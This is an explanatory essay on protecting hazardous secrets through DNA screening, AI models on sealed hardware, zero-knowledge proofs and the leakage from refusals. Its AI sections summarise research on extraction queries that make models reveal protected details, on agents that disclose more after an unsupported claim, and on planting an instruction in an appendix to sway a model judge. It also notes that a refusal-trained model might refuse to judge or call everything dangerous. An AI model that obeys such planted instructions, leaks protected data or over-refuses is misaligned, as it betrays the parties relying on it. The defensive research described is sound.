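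Legitimate researchers also need a way to order hazards on the list. A laboratory that works on bird flu vaccines, for example, can ask its biosafety officer for a digital certificate naming the viruses it may order. The certificate is used with a physical security key, and each order for a listed hazard triggers a notice to the head of the laboratory, the officer and the institution's legal contact. This is simple for a known virus, but to approve a secret one the officer would have to learn its sequence, so one more person would know it.

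### Tests on real orders

The developers used the encrypted system to screen 67 million letters of DNA made by companies in the United States, Europe and China. Because the system was encrypted, the companies did not have to disclose confidential orders. Analysts then compared every flagged gene with public databases to check whether it was dangerous. Baum and colleagues report very high specificity, meaning the system rarely flagged harmless DNA.

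DNA companies also prepared three sets of test sequences. One contained samples from every species on the control lists of America, Europe and the Australia Group, an agreement among exporting countries. Another contained lightly disguised sequences, and the third mixed dangerous and harmless fragments of different lengths. These sets tested whether the system would miss any hazards, which the 67 million letters of DNA could not show because they were mostly ordinary.

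The team measured speed using more than 42,000 real customer orders and also tested a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. The Raspberry Pi screened more than 100 letters a second on each processor core, so one core could check a 1,000-letter gene in less than ten seconds. A benchtop machine could therefore do its share of the work without expensive hardware.

False alarms are rare partly because the curators remove windows found in known harmless sequences from the list before any order arrives. New, artificially designed genes are a harder test because no database contains them. For these, MIT Media Lab calculated that chance matches would cause about one false alarm worldwide in 2030. That is far fewer than a human expert has to deal with under the usual method, but it is a projection by people connected with the project.

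The prototype ran on rented machines in Amazon's cloud, so the results show how fast the servers work, but not whether separate organisations would run them reliably and refuse to collude. Outsiders would need the companies' permission to repeat the tests because the customers' sequences are confidential.

### Who uses screening

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's catalogue of screening tools lists SecureDNA as free and able to flag matches of 30 letters or more, compared with 50 for one commercial product. The listing shows that companies can get the system, but not how many have adopted it.

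Baum and colleagues say that members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, voluntarily monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that the public can identify. These findings can both be true because a few large companies make most of the DNA, and some smaller ones may screen without advertising it.

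*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the American policy institute IFP, argues that companies should not advertise that they screen, since a public list of those that do would show attackers which ones to avoid. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for finding stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. For DNA, however, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing in IFP's own model, and the benefits rise quickly only above about 50% to 60% coverage.

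New American rules will make part of this information public. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that such software has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but doesn't cover private buyers.

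Buyers can't follow this rule unless they know who the certified suppliers are, and attackers can find out too. IFP prefers laws that bind every company in a country, since an attacker then has to assume any of them may screen. NTI also wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, partly because companies that skip screening can undercut those that pay for it.

### Auditing a list that nobody can read

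A company that uses a hidden list has to take its contents on trust. The database gives the company a signed receipt with the time, the number of windows checked and the version of the list. The company can use this receipt to prove that it did the check, which may protect it from legal claims, but the receipt doesn't show whether the list was good.

An auditor can find out more by sending test orders. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, NIST sent sequences to the developers of several screening tools without saying which were dangerous. Every tool identified more than 95% of the dangerous ones and was more than 97% accurate overall. When one tool disagreed with the rest, it was usually because it defined dangerous sequences differently or used a different method.

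This sort of audit doesn't require anyone to open the list. Suppose the list is missing 5% of the hazards that belong on it. An auditor who tested 59 hazards, chosen at random from all those that belong on the list, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was missing. However, the auditor has to know which hazards belong there. The agency could test for smallpox and anthrax, but it could test for D's secret sequence only if somebody at the agency knew it.

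Wrong entries are harder to find than missing ones. A curator could add an unpublished sequence from a rival company's drug, and the first sign would be a refused order. Removing harmless windows would not prevent this, because it relies on public databases. MIT Media Lab expects certificates for authorised users to prevent such abuse. A certificate could get the company its DNA, but it wouldn't show whether the curator added the entry by mistake or on purpose.

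Auditors also need to agree on what belongs on the list. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* argues that nobody can evaluate screening or enforce rules about it without a definition that leads different organisations to the same decisions. IFP says no government has provided one in enough detail. A voluntary group of companies and experts has classified more than 1.1 million sequences to fill the gap. Under the new American policy, NIST will maintain an official list and the method for deciding what goes on it.

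A public standard would settle most ordinary cases, but not those involving hidden entries. For those, an independent inspector could read the entries and report only whether they were justified. SecureDNA's developers come from several countries, including the United States and China, and refused government money to avoid looking partisan. Inspectors from rival countries might earn similar trust, but each would learn the information the system is meant to hide.

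### Hazards without a sequence

Exact matching becomes less reliable when many different sequences can do the same harm. Microsoft's study showed that AI tools can already rewrite dangerous proteins so that their sequences look unfamiliar. IFP notes that a few harmless proteins rewritten this way did not reliably keep their function, so the problem is not yet the most urgent. But SecureDNA's developers expect better design tools to gradually weaken their method, and suggest that the tools' operators record hazardous designs and add them to the list.

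Exact matching also causes trouble when dangerous and harmless sequences are almost the same. Most flu strains in circulation share many windows with the 1918 pandemic virus. SecureDNA therefore requires a basic certificate even for ordinary flu, and separate permission for the parts found only in dangerous strains.

With mousepox, the hazardous idea was to combine a known virus with a known gene. A list can restrict the virus, but it can't contain the idea of combining the two, because ideas, like laboratory techniques and risky research plans, have no sequence to cut into windows. The physicists of 1940 would have had the same difficulty with Fermi's measurement of carbon. Only a person who understood reactors could have seen why that number mattered, even though a computer could have blocked the exact number from print.

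## Sealed computers and AI models as the reader

Anyone who understood reactors well enough to see why Fermi's number mattered would also have remembered it. Human reviewers will always remember the secret, whatever they decide. Cryptography avoids this problem, but it can only compare strings and combine numbers. Some recent designs try to have the secret judged without anyone remembering it, by giving it to an AI model on a sealed computer. The model reads the secret and gives a short answer, and the computer erases everything else.

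### Arrow's disclosure paradox

One of these designs began as an answer to a problem in economics that Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. An inventor who expects this will keep quiet, even if a sale would benefit both sides.

The English clockmaker John Harrison had this trouble in the eighteenth century, after he built a clock accurate enough for sailors to find their longitude. The officials in charge of a large public reward kept changing its conditions after he showed them the clock. It took him forty years and the help of King George III to get his money.

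Laboratory D isn't selling anything, but it can't get A's informed opinion without showing A the finding. Unlike Harrison, who risked losing his reward, D risks giving one more party dangerous knowledge.

### NDAI agreements

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that AI agents inspect the invention on the buyer's and seller's behalf. The name plays on NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement. The agents run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep its contents from the machine's owner and to prove which program it runs. A sale goes as follows:

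1. The seller gives its agent the invention, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
2. Inside the sealed environment, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which works out what it is worth.
3. The agents bargain over the price, and each accepts or refuses.
4. If both accept, the program sends the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
5. If either refuses, or they run out of time, the program deletes the invention and the whole conversation.

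Both sides need to know beforehand that the machine is running this program and not one that copies everything. Each side can check this through remote attestation. It sends the processor a new random number, and the processor hashes its program and signs the hash and the random number with a key built into the hardware. Each side then compares the hash with that of the agreed program, and the random number shows that the reply isn't an old one replayed. The manufacturer vouches for the key, so both sides have to trust it.

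Stephenson and colleagues show in a simple model why a seller would then reveal everything. Let ω be the value of the invention, which only the seller knows, and let α₀ω be what the seller could earn from it alone. Without protection, the buyer would take whatever the seller revealed, so the seller reveals nothing and earns α₀ω. In the sealed environment, the agents share the gain from a sale equally, and the price is

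P = α₀ω + ½(ω − α₀ω) = ½(1 + α₀)ω

If an invention is worth 0.8 and would earn its inventor 0.4 alone, the buyer pays 0.6 and gains 0.2. The main theorem is that full disclosure and a sale are the only equilibrium, and that both sides do better than without the sealed environment. It assumes that the agents faithfully pursue their owners' interests and that the hardware is secure enough to protect a secret of that value.

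The second assumption has a formula. To make theft harder, the parties can divide the secret among sealed machines from different providers by secret sharing, so that k providers would have to collude to steal it. If each has a chance p of getting caught, and the penalty is C, the secret is safe as long as its value is at most

kC[1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

If one provider could steal the invention with a 50% chance of getting caught, the limit is C. If three providers had to collude, the limit is 21C. This reasoning suits an invention that a thief would want to sell much better than it suits a dangerous virus, since a government or terrorist group might be beyond the reach of any penalty, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

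Agents also make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer whose agent misjudges the price still expects to profit until the size of the errors reaches 0.4, or 0.6 if the agent has a budget it can't exceed. Nothing similar would limit the damage if an agent mistakenly approved D's finding for publication.

The laboratories would also have to change the fourth step, because a successful sale gives the buyer the secret. D and A could instead agree to have the program release only "same finding" or "different findings" and then delete both files either way. D would learn whether A was a peer, without A learning anything new about the finding.

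### A model in place of a trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe a more general arrangement in which a capable model replaces a trusted person. The parties agree in advance on the model, its instructions, the kinds of input it will accept and the answers it may give. The environment must stop the model from retaining information between cases and control everything that goes in or out.

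One of their examples resembles the laboratories' problem. Research groups often work on the same question without knowing it, which can spoil a student's chance to publish. Each group would submit a list of its projects, and models inside the sealed environment would compare the lists and output only a yes or no. Unlike the equality tests, a model could recognise the same project even if two groups worded it differently.

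The table compares this approach with the main cryptographic ones, largely following Shumailov and colleagues.

| Method | Best suited to | What the parties rely on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | An exact calculation on several parties' data | Mathematics and, in many versions, a limit on collusion | Rises with the size of the calculation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | An exact claim by one party | Mathematics | Rises with the size of the calculation |
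| AI model in a sealed environment | A loosely defined question about text | The model's competence and the environment's security | Running the model |

Shumailov and colleagues accepted that the last row offers weaker guarantees. Language is imprecise, so nobody can prove that a model will always interpret a question as the parties meant it. They also said the environments they wanted did not fully exist yet. The sealed modes of the graphics processors that run large models could not guarantee that no data remained after a job, so operators might have to turn the processors off and on between users.

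In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, did badly on a task that an ordinary program does perfectly. It received 1,000 random networks whose points each had one of three colours, and had to say whether any two linked points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing a program to check the colours. Much stronger models have appeared since, but it still makes sense to leave exact questions to ordinary software and use a model for the vague ones.

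### A working version

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) describe what they call the first implementation. They ran three small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, on a sealed Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor.

In one illustration, three parties have private lists of medicines and want to know which types of drug they all prescribe. One has warfarin and aspirin, another has clopidogrel and naproxen, and the third has heparin and diclofenac. No drug is on more than one list, so private set intersection would find no match, but a model can return "anticoagulants and NSAIDs" (blood thinners and a family of painkillers).

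The sealed hardware didn't stop the models from revealing secrets in their answers. When Duddu and He sent questions designed to extract protected details, undefended models often repeated those details word for word. The researchers retrained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check every answer and rewrite any that still revealed protected details. The table shows the results for finding what private lists have in common. The accuracy score accounts for both missed and wrongly reported categories, and 1 is perfect.

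| Model | Hostile questions that exposed a protected detail, before defences | After | Accuracy score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 2% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| gemma-2-9b | 99% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 3% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The remaining leaks could matter to a laboratory with a dangerous finding. If each hostile question had an independent 3% chance of success, 25 questions would have a 53% chance of exposing something. Duddu and He describe their figures as a lower bound. A leak counted only if it involved a name, place, date or contact detail that software had marked as sensitive. D itself would have to mark the dangerous parts of its finding, and might overlook one.

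Allowing only "yes" or "no" would avoid this kind of leak, because neither answer can include the name of a gene. Even then, the time a model takes to answer can reveal something, since longer answers take longer to produce. Duddu and He padded every answer to the same length inside the machine and removed the padding afterwards.

The system is fast enough to use. A model answered a question about a private document in two or three seconds. Checking the answer took about nine more seconds, and rewriting it, if necessary, took another 29. One cryptographic method cited in the paper takes about five minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) with a model of similar size.

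### Agents that can't see where they are

An agent in an NDAI agreement should reveal everything if the environment is secure and very little if it isn't. But a language model works the same way on any computer, so it can learn where it is running only from what someone tells it.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models responded to different evidence about whether their environment was sealed. Each model played an inventor's agent answering a possible investor about ten inventions, and another model scored how much it revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 2,000 runs, the average score was 0.30 when the instructions described an ordinary environment and 0.45 when they described a sealed one without proof. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one lowered it to 0.09.

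The models differed greatly in how they responded to a successful attestation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o revealed much less than it had when given an unsupported claim. The attestations were simulated and nothing ran in sealed hardware, so the experiment measured how models respond to evidence, not the system's security.

An agent that reveals more because of one unsupported sentence would protect a hazardous secret poorly, since a thief could write that sentence. The laboratories can reduce this risk by checking the attestation before they upload anything and by having the program, rather than the agent, determine what is released. The agent would then not have to decide whether to trust its surroundings.

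*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain under pressure on people's behalf, found that reaching a deal does not show that an agent represented its owner faithfully.

### How the sealed reader could get it wrong

Researchers have broken into sealed hardware before, so a secret that must stay safe for decades needs other protection too.

D could also use the files to steer the model. If D wants to publish, it could exaggerate the benefits or hide in a long appendix an instruction to approve the finding. A human reviewer who noticed this would become suspicious, but a model might follow the instruction, and the program would then erase the evidence. Attestation works best with an open model, whose contents everyone can inspect, but D could download the same model and privately try different wordings until one produced the answer it wanted.

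Even with honest files, a model may fail to recognise a new kind of danger. McMillan and Abelson did not see the connection between their 1940 letter and fission, although they were experts in the subject. The laboratories could test a model on old cases such as mousepox, but the model has probably read the public debate about them and could repeat the conclusions without being able to reach them itself. A better test would use unpublished findings that human experts had already judged, but someone would have to show those findings to the testers.

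Mistakes would also be hard to correct. If a human panel wrongly approves a paper, its members can explain their reasoning and reread the file. After a sealed computer erases its data, only the verdict and a signed record of which program produced it remain. The laboratories could keep their own copies and resubmit them, perhaps to a different model. Asking the same model five times would not replace five reviewers, because it would tend to make the same mistake each time.

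Someone also has to choose the model and write its instructions. Attestation can show that everyone got the agreed model, but not that it was a good choice. If its developer had trained it to refuse questions about dangerous biology, it might decline to judge D's finding, or call everything dangerous. B and D might also disagree about the instructions. "Withhold if publication could help a terrorist" would block far more than "withhold if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit". Shumailov and colleagues note that there is no standard for who should run such a system, and suggest a neutral host that all the parties trust.

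### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so no reader is needed. A good proof system accepts true statements and almost never accepts a false one, even from someone trying to cheat.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies this idea to disarmament. A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads could present fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors could detect the fakes by looking inside, but they would then learn how to build a warhead. The proposed test instead compares each object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already accept as real.

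*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes the test in terms of film. The country exposes a film in advance with the negative of the warhead's image and seals it in a box. The inspectors place the object in front of the box and shine radiation through it. If the object is a real warhead, its image exactly fills in the negative and the film turns an even grey. Here is an invented example with three spots on the film:

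| | Spot 1 | Spot 2 | Spot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the film | 70 | 50 | 80 |
| Added by a real warhead | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| **Total with a real warhead** | **100** | **100** | **100** |
| Added by a fake | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| **Total with a fake** | **100** | **100** | **125** |

The inspectors see only the totals. For a real warhead these are all 100, whatever its design.

The country could try to cheat by preparing a film that matches the fake. To prevent this, it has to supply two sealed films, and the inspectors choose at random which one goes with the reference warhead and which with the object they are testing. If one film matches the fake, the inspectors have a 50% chance of pairing it with the real warhead and seeing an uneven result. A cheat would have about one chance in 1,000 of passing ten such tests.

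*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) took the idea from theory to a physical system for comparing objects. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, designed another version based on how different isotopes absorb neutrons. In their simulations, it detected fakes and revealed nothing about a weapon's shape or isotopes. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a software prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads under a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data.

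The physical tests show only that two objects match, so inspectors still need a reason to believe the reference is genuine. They might, for example, pick it themselves from a missile on active duty.

### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof for one of its own hazardous findings. A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies and much of the internet. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that this would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of earlier estimates. They published this figure but withheld their circuits, the sequences of operations that would carry out the attack.

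In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that the circuits might help attackers, but an unsupported warning could needlessly damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Google spoke to the US government before publishing and urged other research teams to follow its example.

To support the claim, the team wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit, runs it on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers and counts the resources the circuit uses. The proof shows that the program accepted a circuit within the stated limits, without revealing the circuit. A circuit that was wrong on even 1% of inputs would have almost no chance of passing. The program tests a single step that the full attack repeats many times, so readers have to calculate the full attack's resource use from that of the single step.

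The proof could be trusted only if the program was correct. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) that it found errors in the program that let it produce a valid proof for a circuit with impossibly low resource requirements. No one checking that proof could have told it from proof of a real breakthrough. Babbush and colleagues corrected the program in a second version, and Trail of Bits says their scientific claims are unaffected.

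*Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reported at the beginning of June that others had matched and improved on Google's secret circuits within two months. Google's figures may have helped by showing what was possible, but other teams were already working on the problem.

### What a laboratory could prove

Google could use a zero-knowledge proof because a program can test a circuit. D could similarly prove that a secret DNA sequence contains no window from a public list of hazards, or that its experimental data pass a particular statistical test. A security researcher could prove that a secret input makes a piece of software fail.

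D could not prove that a virus would spread between people, because no program can reliably work that out from the virus's sequence. D also could not prove that publication would do more harm than good, because that depends on values and on what other people will do. A proof that data pass a test doesn't show that the data came from a real experiment.

A true statement can also mislead someone who doesn't know what else to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, expects a forklift, and gets an elephant. Similarly, D could prove that its virus defeats a vaccine without mentioning that a common drug cures the infection. A model that read the whole file might notice the drug.

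Sometimes the statement itself is the secret. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, just confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

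## What a verdict, a refusal or a silence gives away

Suppose A and D agree to publish a finding only if both are in favour. They use secure computation, so neither sees the other's vote, and the only output is "publish" or "withhold". If D votes to publish and the output is "withhold", D knows that A voted against.

The cryptography worked as intended, since D would have learned the same from an honest intermediary. People can learn something about the secret inputs from any useful output, and sometimes from a refusal or silence.

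### Declining to comment

Suppose an outsider hears a rumour about a new danger and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is real. The outsider asks a biosecurity institution. If the danger is real, the institution declines to comment 90% of the time. If it isn't, the institution declines only 10% of the time and otherwise says that it knows of nothing worrying. It declines to comment. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the danger is real is now

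(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.108 = 8.3%

The outsider now thinks the danger is about eight times as likely as before, although the institution has said nothing about it. If the institution declined equally often in both cases, the probability would stay at 1%, however often it declined.

Further questions reveal more. If staff decide afresh each time whether to comment, a second refusal on the same subject raises the probability of real danger from 8.3% to 45%. A spy could also ask about many subjects. If exactly one of 50 is dangerous, staff will probably refuse to comment on that one and on about five of the 49 harmless ones, which leaves the spy about six subjects to investigate instead of 50.

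An intermediary that answers questions about private data has a similar problem. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe an auditor who refuses to give an answer if, combined with earlier answers, it would reveal something private. But Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, point out that these refusals can also reveal private information.

A refusal can reveal the information it is meant to hide. For example, somebody asks for the highest of the five laboratories' estimates, and the intermediary answers +0.3. They then ask for the highest among A, B, C and E. The true answer, −0.4, would show that the +0.3 came from D, so the intermediary refuses. But the questioner can still infer that it came from D, because if one of the other four had also estimated +0.3, the intermediary could safely have repeated that answer.

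Kenthapadi and colleagues keep refusals from revealing hidden data by having the auditor decide whether to refuse without looking at that data, using only the questions and the answers already given. The questioner has the same information, so they could have predicted the refusal and learn nothing from it. But the auditor must also refuse some questions whose answers would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another way to prevent leaks through refusals, which works for a mixture of sums, highest and lowest values, and other statistics.

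### Subtracting totals and counting votes

Even correct answers to innocent questions can reveal a secret when someone combines them. Suppose the intermediary publishes a total of −5.3 for A, B, C and E. D then joins, and the intermediary publishes a new total of −5.0. An outsider can now recover D's estimate by subtraction, as the other four laboratories could by pooling theirs:

−5.0 − (−5.3) = +0.3

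Publishing averages would be no safer, because a reader who knows how many laboratories took part can calculate the totals from them. A rule that every total must cover at least three laboratories wouldn't help either, since both groups are large enough.

An outsider learns less from the median, which is −1.5 for the first four laboratories and −1.4 for all five. The change shows only that D's estimate is −1.4 or higher. The median limits what others can infer about one laboratory's estimate for the same reason that it limits the effect of exaggeration.

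Votes reveal more as the majority grows. Suppose an outsider knows nothing about the five laboratories and gives each an independent 50% chance of voting to withhold. The table shows the probability the outsider should assign to A having voted to withhold, given what the group announces.

| Announcement | Chance that A voted to withhold |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| "Withhold", without the count | 69% |
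| "Withhold", by four votes to one | 80% |
| "Withhold", by five votes to none | 100% |

A secret ballot gives no protection when the vote is unanimous and the group publishes the count. If the count is four to one, the dissenter knows how everyone else voted. Announcing only "withhold" protects the voters better, but it hides how close the decision was, which someone deciding whether to reopen the question would want to know.

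A panel's verdicts can also reveal which part of a paper is dangerous, even if the panel never gives a reason. Suppose a spy has a stolen draft of 16 paragraphs and knows that one is hazardous but not which. The spy submits half the paragraphs under another name. If the panel objects, the hazard is in that half; otherwise, it is in the half the spy held back. By splitting the hazardous half again each time, the spy can find the paragraph in four submissions.

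### The missing fission papers

The best-known example of a revealing silence comes from the Second World War, when American physicists withheld their uranium papers, at first informally and then through a committee. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, was serving in the air force. According to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he followed uranium research whenever he had time and noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing it. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb.

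A gap like this is informative only in a field where people publish often. If journals print two papers a month on a subject, at random times, the chance that a given six months will contain none is about six in a million. If they print two a year, the chance is 37%. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so the silence was unlikely to be due to chance.

The silence could still have had an innocent cause. Soviet physicists had dropped nuclear research in 1941 to do other war work, and their Western colleagues might have done the same.

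The American magazine TIME had also reported openly, in a wartime issue, on the "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications. It added that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the Physical Review appeared once a month instead of twice because it had so little new research it could print. A reader of TIME could have reached much the same suspicion as Flerov without reading a physics journal.

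The silence in the journals strengthened a case for a bomb that Flerov was already making. *АТОМНАЯ ЭРА* ("The Atomic Era"), a Russian history based on the Academy of Sciences' archives, records that in late 1941 he got leave to visit Kazan, where his institute had moved, and gave a talk there on the military use of nuclear energy. His colleagues responded cautiously. In the spring and summer of 1942 he appealed to Stalin, Stalin's secretary and Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for applying science to the war.

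Another Soviet scientist noticed the same gap and drew a weaker conclusion. In May 1942 Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy whether nuclear energy had any practical use. Vitaly Khlopin, who chaired its uranium commission, replied that military use was very unlikely during the war. He added that his only reason to think other countries took the work seriously and were doing it in secret was that Western publications had almost stopped over the past year. Both men inferred a secret programme from the silence, but could not tell from it whether the programme would succeed.

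Flerov's influence on the Soviet decision is hard to judge. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order for the Academy to resume research and report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Kaftanov later recalled that Flerov's letter and reports from military intelligence had led him to approach the physicist Abram Ioffe. The two then signed a short letter to the State Defence Committee, which became the basis for the order. Kaftanov's account is the best evidence that Flerov mattered, but it appeared in 1985, more than forty years after the order.

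Other accounts give more weight to spies. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, it is unclear whether Flerov's letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible, and had information about a German project. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the American and British plans in early 1942.

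Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes a bitter political dispute in Russia over whether scientists or intelligence services deserved more credit for the country's nuclear weapons. The Academy's archives and the recollections of former officials both come from people with a stake in it.

The missing papers most likely helped to persuade one determined physicist, whose letter then supported stronger evidence from spies. The programme that followed was still small and slow. Stalin ordered a crash programme only in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked. The American silence therefore probably revealed less than the popular story suggests, and publishing the papers would have revealed far more.

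### Collections of rejected papers

Reviewers can draw attention to a hazard by explaining what they reject. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a 2022 post on an online forum, proposed giving preprint servers more help to screen out dangerous biology papers. One commenter supported the idea but saw two risks. Specific, public rejection criteria would give less sophisticated attackers a list of topics that experts considered dangerous. If rejected papers ended up on another site, that site would contain an unusually high share of dangerous material.

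To see how strong the second effect could be, suppose, with invented figures, that a server receives 10,000 papers, ten of them dangerous, and its screeners reject 100, including nine of the dangerous ones. If their authors all move them to a more permissive site, 9% of the moved papers will be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of the original 10,000. An attacker would have to read about 11 of the moved papers to find a dangerous one, instead of about 1,000 of the originals.

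The commenter thought these risks were manageable and smaller than the benefits. That seems reasonable if the server publishes only general criteria and rejected papers don't all go to the same place. But a mathematician who has never thought about security won't learn from general criteria what to leave out, and an author who gets no reasons can't easily appeal.

Another commenter worried that screening would encourage authors to hide the dangers of their work. The proposal itself mentioned an author who, angry about a rejection, posts the paper on Twitter, where it goes viral. A custodian avoids some of these problems by giving the author somewhere safe to deposit the paper. But a public catalogue of the titles and subjects of its papers would be as useful to an attacker as the permissive site.

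### Ways to reveal less

An institution can decline to comment on every rumour, true or false. The outsider in the earlier example would then still put the probability at 1%. But the institution could no longer calm people by saying it knew of nothing worrying, which under its old policy would have lowered the outsider's probability to 0.1%. If a false rumour caused a panic, the institution would also be under great pressure to make an exception. After one exception, people would wonder why it did not deny the next rumour too.

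The replies also have to arrive after the same delay. If a panel clears harmless papers in two days but takes six weeks over worrying ones, an author can guess its opinion by the end of the first week. Making everyone wait six weeks would prevent this, but it would delay authors whose papers were harmless.

Publishing totals less often can also protect individual estimates. If the intermediary publishes a total once a year and three laboratories join in the meantime, subtracting the old total from the new one reveals only the sum of their three estimates. But another laboratory may publish the finding during the wait.

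Coarser answers also reveal less. Rounded to whole numbers, the totals of −5.3 and −5.0 both become −5, so nobody can recover D's +0.3 by subtracting them. *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) describes a system with even coarser answers, which returns a single bit per query showing only whether a result passes a threshold. Its security proof shows that the system reveals nothing beyond the permitted outputs for any series of queries, including queries that depend on earlier answers. The proof does not establish what someone could work out by combining many of those outputs.

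An outsider who could ask whether D's estimate was above any threshold they chose would need only six questions to place it within 0.1 on a scale from −3 to +3, because each answer would halve the remaining range. A single fixed threshold at zero would reveal only whether D favoured publication, but it would also hide the difference between a mild objection and C's −1.9.

Limits on the number of questions, like those in DNA screening, slow this kind of search. They work less well when a spy can open several accounts or share answers with others. They are also hardest on honest people with many questions, such as a health agency checking dozens of rumours during an outbreak. A limit of two answers would not have protected D from the subtraction.

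Decoys hide a real event among false ones. If D sends its finding to a panel along with nine invented ones, an outsider who sees only ten sealed submissions has a one in ten chance of picking the real one. The reviewers have ten times as much to read, unless D tells them which to ignore. The physicists of 1940 could also have kept printing harmless fission papers to avoid leaving a gap in the journals. But someone would have had to write them, and a convincing invented paper would either mislead honest scientists or risk containing something useful to an enemy.

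### Adding noise

The intermediary can also add a random number to each total before publishing it. Differential privacy measures how well this protects a participant. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of inputs x and x′ that differ only by the presence of one participant, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

In other words, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with D as without it, or the reverse. If ε is zero, D's participation doesn't change the chance of any result. A larger ε allows more accurate results but weaker privacy. An observer's odds can also change by a factor of at most e^ε. In the refusal example, the institution was nine times as likely to decline if the danger was real, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.2. With an ε of 0.1, the outsider's probability could have risen only from 1% to about 1.1%.

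This is the traditional definition, which protects a participant's whole record. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) uses a more general definition that allows protecting only part of a record. The general definition would suit the laboratories if everyone already knew that D was taking part and only its estimate was secret.

Suppose the laboratories limit their estimates to between −3 and +3, so that one laboratory can change the total by at most 3. The intermediary adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked, with a scale of 3. The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/3), and each published total has an ε of 1. If the noise is −1.7 for the four laboratories and +2.1 for the five, the published totals are −7.0 and −2.9. Someone who subtracts the first from the second gets +4.1 for D, which is outside the permitted range.

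Each new answer weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. After these two totals, the combined ε is 2. If the intermediary answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, a questioner could average the answers and reduce the typical error to a tenth of that of a single answer. The intermediary therefore has to repeat its first noisy answer, or set a limit on the combined ε and stop answering once it is reached.

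Noise works best in large groups. If 100 laboratories had an average estimate of −1.0, their total would be −100, and noise of this size would almost never change the verdict. With five laboratories and the same average, the total would be −5.0, and the noise would turn "withhold" into "publish" 9.4% of the time. Raising ε to 3 would cut this to about 0.3%, but some results could then be 20 times as likely with D as without it.

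## Why holders use or avoid such institutions

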